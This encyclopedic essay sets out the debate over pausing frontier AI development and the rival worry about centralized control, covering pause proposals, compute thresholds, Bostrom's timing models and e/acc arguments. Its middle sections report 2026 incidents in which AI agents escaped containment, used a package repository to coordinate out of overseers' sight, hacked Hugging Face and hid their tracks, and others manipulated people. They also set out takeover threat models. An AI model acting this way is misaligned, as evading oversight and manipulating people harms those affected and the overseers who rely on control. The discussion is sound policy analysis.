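# Slowing or Halting AI Development and the Dispute over Centralization

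## The dispute and its terms

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have called for slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of them fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, or give small groups the means to do enormous harm. Others see the danger in a few companies or governments controlling AI, and some of them think an enforced stop would make that more likely. Many people fear both.

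Both sides use their main terms loosely. "Pause" can mean six months without a new training run or a worldwide ban with no end date, and "centralization" can mean control by a few companies, a single government or an international inspectorate. Knowing roughly how companies build AI systems helps keep these meanings apart.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and "frontier AI" refers to these models and the companies that build them. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. During pre-training, computers run huge collections of text, computer code and images through the model and change the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples and on tasks with rewards, until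 it follows instructions, refuses certain requests and can carry out long jobs.

The company then decides how to release the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but then nobody can recall the copies.

All this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to restrict models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a limit it chose with GPT-4 in mind, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. A rule tied to a quantity like this is called a compute threshold. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and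 Nate Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft rates NVIDIA's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second and prices sixteen of them at around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach PauseAI's threshold. Ten thousand would take about twelve days and cost around $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Real chips run below full speed, and today's largest training runs use well over 10^25 FLOP.

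Developers seek more compute because it produces better models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes the "scaling laws" that he and his co-founders at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, were among the first to document. AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as they are given more compute and more training tasks. According to the essay *All Watched Over* (2026), AI systems are therefore growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres, so only a few parties may be able to afford them. There are also few suppliers. An article in the online magazine Persuasion reports that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of cutting-edge chips and that the data centres draw as much power as small cities.

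This bottleneck matters to both camps. It is why people worry about concentration in the first place, and it is also what would make a stop enforceable, since inspectors can find a building that uses a city's worth of electricity. It may not last. PauseAI expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

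### What people mean by a pause

Strictly, a pause is a temporary stop to building more capable AI, which ends when stated conditions are met. The best-known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. PauseAI uses the word for a much larger measure, a treaty among all UN member states that would stay in force until developers know how to build such systems safely and societies can keep them under democratic control. The group exempts narrow tools such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. It also concedes that alignment, the problem of getting an AI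 system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, may have no solution. In that case it would never allow the training, and the pause would be permanent.

Others propose smaller versions. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends one in which a single company stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

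A halt is the broader term, covering any enforced stop, with or without an end date. Yudkowsky asked for one without an end date in a *TIME* article days after the 2023 letter. In the extracts posted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he calls for a moratorium on large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries, and for a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms become more efficient. But on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other "off-ramp".

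A ban on superintelligence alone sounds much narrower, but enforcing it cautiously would halt frontier AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatories, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This appears to leave chatbots and medical software alone. But nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's site also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it and caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's threshold. Many of the statement's signatories may not have intended to go that far.

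A moratorium on data centres restricts their construction, often because of concerns about water and electricity. *Pause before you leap* (2026), in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine *Shaastra*, reported protests over both in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, where technology companies have proposed very large facilities. Benjamin Guggenheim's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the idea of a moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats in the United States. Such a moratorium would limit the growth of compute in one place but would not interrupt training runs in existing data centres.

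Pacing, finally, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities grow without stopping training or research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by AI company employees two months earlier, asked for less. It requested that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin traces the preference for pacing to a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that somebody is bound to invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the best one can hope for is to slow development somewhat.

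The conditions attached to a proposal are a better guide to its meaning than its label, because even one company's vocabulary can shift within months. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By November, Amodei was describing a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A week later he said that the United States should pause only if China did too, that the chances of this were "very low", and that it was worth trying anyway, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

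### Three kinds of centralization

In this dispute, centralization means that a few actors, often companies, control the building or use of AI. Matilda da Rui, head of strategy at PauseAI, told *Shaastra* that AI is becoming "an extremely centralised form of power". *All Watched Over*, unusually, counts AI itself among the possible holders of this control, if people hand over more and more decisions to it for economic or military advantage.

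The actor can also be one state or a bloc of allied states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how this might happen. If AI progress became explosively fast, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could gain the power to determine on its own what happened next in the world. The project could choose to share this power, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders. If a government ran or seized the project, the government would make that choice instead.

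The actor can also be an international authority. Under the draft treaty, governments would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat executive council, including five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency would review mid-sized training runs and monitor every large cluster of AI chips. In an emergency, its director-general could change the compute thresholds for thirty days before the council voted.

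An argument against one of these arrangements may be weak against another. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping competitors out. It is a serious objection to a licensing scheme that lets the big companies keep working, but a weaker one to a halt that binds them too. Competition policy that produces ten rival AI companies instead of two reduces centralization, but one government can still commandeer all ten if they are in the same country.

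The international agency raises a different worry, because it would have the power to inspect and forbid but no superintelligence to use. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, where they point out that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that their treaty would stop states from building superintelligence too. This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears that the state will become too powerful, but it does little to address complaints about the power a few companies already have through existing models, which a halt would leave in place.

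### The two views and who holds them

According to the technology view, the main danger is what advanced AI can do, no matter who controls it. Giving it to a better owner, or to more owners, would not remove that danger, so the remedy has to address the technology itself.

According to the centralization view, the main danger is control of AI by a few actors, not the technology itself. Its proponents want to spread access and power, and they argue that a halt may concentrate both by strengthening whoever enforces it or whoever is ahead when it begins.

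These are answers to two separate questions, and a person can answer yes to both. Several of the names in the table below need introducing. Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped to found effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the movement and counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those it has attracted. Andreessen made his own case in the 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered the accelerationists later that year in *My techno-optimism* with d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive and decentralizing technologies ahead of others. The AI Now Institute is a US research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry, most fully in its 2025 report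 *Artificial Power*.

| | Concentrated control is a main danger | Concentrated control is not a main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology itself is dangerous** | **PauseAI**: superintelligence is "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country" (PauseAI).<br>**Dario Amodei**: people could lose control of AI, and "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei).<br>**Vitalik Buterin**: AI calls for more care than other technologies, and no single group should monopolize it. | **Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares**: superintelligence is "a lethally dangerous technology" whoever builds it, state or corporation (If Anyone Builds It). |
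| **The technology itself is not the danger** | **AI Now Institute**: what matters is the unaccountable power of the firms behind AI, more than how useful their products are.<br>**Guillaume Verdon**: "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death" (The New Atlantis); e/acc also opposes the "power hungry". | **Marc Andreessen**: AI is code with no will of its own, and markets will spread it to everyone. |

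Some of these placements are rough. The phrase about the "power hungry" comes from Verdon's pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord, who also called work on alignment valuable in the same remarks. Andreessen does fear one form of concentration, a government-protected cartel of AI companies. Amodei's line about authoritarian states concerns control by the wrong state, while an AI Now researcher would probably worry about Anthropic itself too. Yudkowsky and Soares also take concerns about state power seriously. They want a high bar for government intervention, and think superintelligence meets it.

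### Short chronology

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium.
- **May 2023:** Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety on the "risk of extinction from AI".
- **22 October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
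- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic proposes a globally coordinated pause or slowdown.
- **28 July 2026:** More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agree within a day.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei proposes principles for US legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.
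- **6 December 2026:** Amodei says that the United States should pause only together with China.

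## The argument for slowing or stopping AI

The technology view leads to a halt only with some further steps, which its advocates rarely list in one place:

1. AI systems far more capable than today's may come soon.
2. No known method reliably aligns systems that capable.
3. If a superintelligence turned out to be misaligned, people could not undo the failure.
4. No company or country can safely stop alone, because its rivals would carry on.
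5. Governments must therefore impose the stop on everyone.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's work. It adds that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

### Who rejects which premise

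On the first premise, Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing makes AI level off at human ability. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. In August 2025 the MIRI group would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thinks things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, as the newsletter writer Quoth the Raven (2026) reported in *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*.

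The philosopher Carissa Véliz distrusts forecasts of this kind. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe's podcast, she argues that a technology executive's prediction works as a command. People who believe it buy the product and reorganize their companies, which makes it come true. Her argument is a good reason to ask who profits from a forecast, but it does little to undermine the premise, since a self-fulfilling forecast still comes true. Another guest on the podcast, Adam Becker, rejects the premise outright in *AGI is Scientifically Impossible*.

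Marc Andreessen rejects the second premise in the sense that he thinks AI has no will of its own to align. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a more testable reason, that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. He also expected commercial incentives to make later systems more ethical than most people.

Events in 2026 have made this harder to believe. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026) in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, describes one attack. OpenAI's models used a package repository (a public store of software components) as a message board and worked together as a "collective". They escaped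 an environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their tracks. OpenAI was not monitoring them closely enough to notice. In a similar incident at Anthropic, AI agents manipulated people instead of computers.

The attack physically harmed nobody, and cheating on a task is very different from wanting to kill people. But the attack is still relevant to the premise, because the models had presumably learned from their training data that breaking into companies is wrong and did it anyway. Barnett's evidence concerned what a chatbot understands and how it treats its users, whereas the attack came from models working in groups, with tools and little supervision.

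In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The title sums up the third premise. Opponents of this premise expect developers to learn from small failures, as aircraft engineers did. The summer's break-ins partly support them, since the damage was limited and the whole industry got a warning. But the trouble began inside a developer's own systems, where people had hoped this learning could happen safely.

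Coxon accepts the fourth premise. He considers Anthropic's safety work sincere but thinks competition makes real restraint difficult without wider coordination. Irving, who defends temporary pauses by a single company, rejects at least the strict version of it. Many opponents of a pause accept the premise and argue from it that whoever pauses will lose. The blogger Scott Alexander complained in *Open Thread 427* that the debate has mostly failed to get past this point, because people keep wrongly claiming that a pause has to be unilateral.

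Amodei grants much of the first four premises but prefers pacing AI development to the stop that the fifth calls for. People who hold the centralization view reject the fifth because somebody would have to enforce the stop, a drawback that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also weighs in his defence of restraint. The fifth premise follows from the other four only if people would use the extra time to make AI safer, which Amodei has questioned, and if the added safety would justify the delay.

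### From "not reliably aligned" to "everyone dies"

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares present the strongest form of the argument. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They reach this conclusion in four steps.

First, engineers grow an AI system more than they design it, and nobody can tell from its billions of parameters what it will end up pursuing.

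Second, rewarding a behaviour does not create a desire for what the trainer intended. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. This mismatch had little effect on human diets until people were clever enough to make new foods. By analogy, an AI system could behave well throughout training and then pursue something strange once it had more options.

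Third, such a system would not need to hate people to harm them. It would have its own uses for the land, energy and matter they live on, and a reason to stop them from building a rival. This step does not depend on guessing the system's goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

The fourth step is that developers get only one attempt. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but must then rely on those methods in a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching space probes, which nobody can repair in flight, and to running nuclear reactors, which can go wrong faster than their operators can react.

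The argument relies heavily on the evolution analogy, which is imperfect. Developers can, to a degree, look inside a model and correct it partway through, while natural selection could do neither with a brain. In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace raised other doubts about the first two steps. She suggested that AI systems may pursue goals only weakly, and that their values may differ from human values no more than people's values differ from each other.

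Most of the critics, though, dispute the third step. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers it "far from certain that all humans would die" if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence. He cites, among others, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2023 that keeping humanity alive would take a minute share of such a system's resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough for it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the concern would probably not take the right form, since a system that cared slightly about something like people might prefer to make its own version of them.

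Neither side can test this, so certainty seems unwarranted. But the case for a halt does not depend on certainty, or even strictly on extinction. A superintelligence that took control and let people live would still have made an irreversible change. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has given figures ranging from a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years to a risk of more than 50%. Whether a 10% risk justifies a halt depends on what people would give up by halting.

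### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths. A year's delay would then result in about 62 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The first number is about 0.76% of the second, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

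The calculation assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone, that a successful one is otherwise close to certain, that every death counts the same whatever the person's age, that future generations do not count, and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
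|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points |
| Safe AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Launching now carries a 50% risk of extinction | 0.38 points |
| Other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | 0.86 points |
| A failed launch kills half of humanity on average | 1.5 points |
| AI gives each person who would have died ten more years, while extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.19 points |
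| Extinction also prevents 82 billion future lives | 0.07 points |

In the third row, a launch has only an even chance of going well, so the people who die during a delay had only an even chance of rescue. Waiting therefore loses half as many expected lives as it would if the launch were certain to go well. A slow roll-out of cures would hardly change the result. If cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would shift the whole schedule by a year and still add roughly a year's deaths.

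A longer pause has to reduce risk more to be justified. At the present death rate, 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Someone who thinks launching today carries a 1% risk could not justify that pause, because it would have to lower the risk by more than seven percentage points. For someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50%, the pause would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 46%. These two people could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions, so whether a pause is justified depends mostly on the second and third premises.

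### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has assessed the harm of delay twice, with very different results. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. A civilization that spread to other galaxies could last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

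His 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. His first model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%.

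Few people would take a 97% risk of death for a small chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom goes on to more realistic models. In the next one, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. Someone who starts from a 50% risk should therefore wait 9.4 years and then launch, with nearly a one in five chance of killing everybody.

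The value of m₀, a yearly death rate of 1/40, overstates the harm of waiting. It would mean around 200 million deaths a year, over three times the figure Bostrom cites. The case for waiting one more year depends on how many people will die in that year, while 1/40 is a fair average only over a whole remaining lifetime, and most people die late in life. With the actual rate of 0.76%, the same formula favors launching once the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less after accounting for the ageing of people now alive.

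Other assumptions matter as much. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an immediate launch is best if the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 1% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. These results vary too much with the assumptions to settle when anyone should build superintelligence, but they show which assumptions favour an early launch.

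Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies similar reasoning to humanity's survival rather than each person's. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, it is better to wait until the AI risk is down to about 1%. Binder points out that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept a larger risk than is best for humanity, which is an argument against leaving the timing to a handful of executives.

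Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to pause just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because developers can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

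This is the best argument against pausing now, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it, and OpenAI could not keep much weaker models off the internet in the summer of 2026. It also puts the pause at the point when developers would be most tempted to keep going. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take precautions, but he estimates that present leads are only a few months. Pausing early also carries a risk, because people who decide that a first pause was pointless may refuse a second one when it would do more good.

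Many readers object to the person-affecting approach itself. In comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version posted on the online forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy life-years leaves out. Another commenter wrote that the choice of ethical framework had settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and wanted to work out its implications, as he had for future generations in earlier papers. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

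Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion fears an outcome missing from Bostrom's comparison of ordinary life, long life and death. Powerful people could align AI to themselves and rule everyone else permanently, which the commenter considers worse than death. More time for alignment research would not prevent this, and might even help those people succeed.

### Would a pause ever end?

All these sums assume a delay of known length. If a one-year pause turned into a permanent one, nobody alive would receive the benefits that justified building AI in the first place. In 2023 Barnett put the chance at between 10% and 50% that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He described three routes:

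- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, out of the kind of fear that led to bans on human cloning.
- They could begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium of 2011.
- They could regulate so strictly that building advanced AI remained legal in theory and became impossible in practice. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

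He thought the second route was likely by default. If developers must prove that a system is safe before they restart, they may not succeed for decades, because a system could hide its intentions even under close inspection. This problem applies to PauseAI's proposal and to the Statement on Superintelligence, neither of which sets a date for restarting.

Bostrom adds a psychological reason for delay. A society could keep postponing a launch date, much as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Even if each generation of leaders were consistent, the next could have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably end the delays unless a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing. A pause by one leading company ends when a rival catches up, but a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become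 permanent because it leaves nowhere for development to continue.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a man on fire who does not want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to trust the present generation with the decision more than later ones. She also considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule next to the harm from too little.

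Grace's reply works well against the idea that society would lose interest. It is weaker against Barnett's third route, because regulators kept nuclear power from growing even though people never forgot about it. But Barnett also holds that AI would make any country that broke the ban enormously rich, so only something like a world government could enforce a pause for more than a few decades. If he is right, a pause without such a government would be more likely to collapse than to last forever, and a permanent pause is mainly a danger of the strictest proposals.

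AI progress could remain slow even after a pause is legally lifted. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that two forces drive AI, the long-run fall in the price of computing and the recent surge of investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would drive investors away and leave only cheaper chips to push the technology forward. wolajacy expects an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

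Even on this account, falling chip prices would eventually bring the technology back, so the argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. But if a six-month pause led to a ten-year winter, the lives lost in the simple calculation would rise from 31 million to 620 million, and the pause would have to cut extinction risk by about 7.6 percentage points, instead of 0.4, to offset them.

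This prediction conflicts with another common objection to pausing, raised by both Barnett and Bostrom, that a pause would create an overhang. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, and AI would leap ahead when developers used them all at once afterwards. The overhang would be much smaller if investors fled, and a large one would make restarting easy. Whether a pause led to a winter or an overhang would probably depend on what it covered. A ban on large training runs alone would let companies keep selling their existing models, so they would still have reason to buy chips. A ban that also closed data centres and stopped chip production would come much closer to the winter wolajacy expects.

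## The argument that centralization is the danger

People who see centralization as the danger worry about who owns AI. In May 2023, AI executives signed a statement on the "risk of extinction" from AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who controlled them and used them to gather power and wealth. They argued that the executives were well placed to do the same, and that the rules the executives wanted would strengthen their position. They also expected a malicious or careless person with AI to do any given kind of harm long before an AI system did it alone.

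This does not settle whether to stop AI development. The same essay raises the question of whether a democratic majority for building superhuman systems exists anywhere. Investors who want no regulation, programmers who want open models, critics of corporate power and a cryptocurrency founder all start from a fear of concentrated control but disagree about nearly everything else.

### Fast development as a check on monopoly

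Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, under the name Beff Jezos. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, beginning with physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and companies are increasingly effective arrangements. They consider capitalism itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever organizations use them best.

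*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also argues against central control on political grounds. It argues that markets search better when the competitors differ more, and cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which links the speed at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness among its members. Central control, it argues, reduces that variety, relies on models far too simple for a chaotic society, and fails altogether if someone corrupts the people at the top. It recommends letting the market find uses for each new technology and avoiding over-regulation.

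Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, reaches the same conclusion through economics. His list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He borrows Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of buyers and sellers, so a central planner has almost none of it. He writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", and names both among his enemies, along with regulatory capture and the precautionary principle. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. Slowing AI would therefore mostly hurt the public, and Andreessen calls the deaths that would result "a form of murder".

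Andreessen argues that markets prevent monopolies and that regulation often causes them. Fortune (2023) reported that he compares calls for AI rules to the campaign for Prohibition in the United States. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the "bootleggers" expected to get rich once it was illegal. In AI, he argues, the Baptists fear extinction, and the bootleggers run large companies that want the government to keep out competitors.

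The physics adds little to the argument. Even if the universe tends towards a certain outcome, that outcome need not be good. Thermodynamics also describes the direction of a reaction but not how fast it should go, which matters because a reaction that releases its energy too quickly causes an explosion.

Fisher's theorem can even count against the conclusion. Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal size, and nine grow by 50% a year while the tenth doubles each year. After ten years, the industry's average growth rate has risen from 55% to 83%, much as the theorem predicts, but the fastest company makes up two-thirds of the industry. Selection raised the average by concentrating the industry in one company. New companies with new ideas could restore the variety, as they do in most software markets, where starting up is cheap, but training a frontier model is expensive.

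The Nordhaus figure has a different problem because it measures money, not control. A company could pass on 98% of the value of its model and still decide who may use it and what it refuses to do. Andreessen's earlier essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people". The phrase is meant to reassure readers who fear killer robots, but whether it reassures readers who fear monopoly depends on which people own and control the AI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. An investor's interest in fast, unregulated growth is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

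### Keeping powerful models open

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, does not expect competition alone to spread power. He argues that better AI helps its owners build better AI, so companies that are ahead tend to get further ahead. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Many of the white paper's writers had links to OpenAI and Google.

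He argues that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself away from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But the people inside the company still have the full model. Unlike their customers, they can train it further for new tasks, study its inner workings and use it to improve its successor.

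If AI turned out to be only moderately useful, Howard thinks the harm would be tolerable, amounting to some regulatory capture in a fairly valuable market. His warning applies to the case where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Everyone who wanted power or money would then try to get a full model, by paying to train one or by bribery, blackmail and theft. Society would divide into "haves", including big companies, governments and organized crime, and "have-nots" with only limited access to AI. The board that issued the licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

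Howard also doubts that limits on training can work. In 2023 the world had more computing power in games machines than in AI, and volunteers could pool their graphics cards over the internet, as they had for the protein-simulation project Folding@Home. Preventing this would mean policing personal computers. He mentions the programmer George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company comma.ai, who was designing a machine for training AI at home. Hotz planned for it to draw as much power as an electric car charger, which he considered the most electricity one could bring into a house "without arousing suspicion".

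Hotz had been less sure that home training would be enough. He wrote in 2022 that if progress in AI depends only on compute, centralized powers will eventually own all of it. He hoped that data would be the limit instead, because data is cheap to copy. A widely used archive of the web took up 266 terabytes, which fit on about $5,000 of storage. He thought a world in which a $100,000 computer could make full use of the available data would be much safer from centralization, but he admitted that this world did not yet exist.

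Since then, the evidence has been mixed. Frontier developers have moved to chip clusters worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, close to the best of its time, for only $6 million. Cheap training may let individuals and small companies stay somewhat behind the frontier but never reach it.

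Howard's remedy equalizes access to models but not to chips, and a published model is also more useful to people with more hardware to run it on. In a 2016 email, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned colleagues that if AI began to improve very suddenly, and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware.

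The rest of that remedy is to regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. People who cause harm with a model would be liable for it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also directly secure dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers that could be used to make a pathogen. Howard admits this would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

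This argument depends on a sharp distinction between using a model and developing one. Howard writes that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with that claim, because OpenAI's models carried it out from inside the company that was building them. Howard could count running a model internally as a use, but then the rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's own laboratory, which is much of what he objects to.

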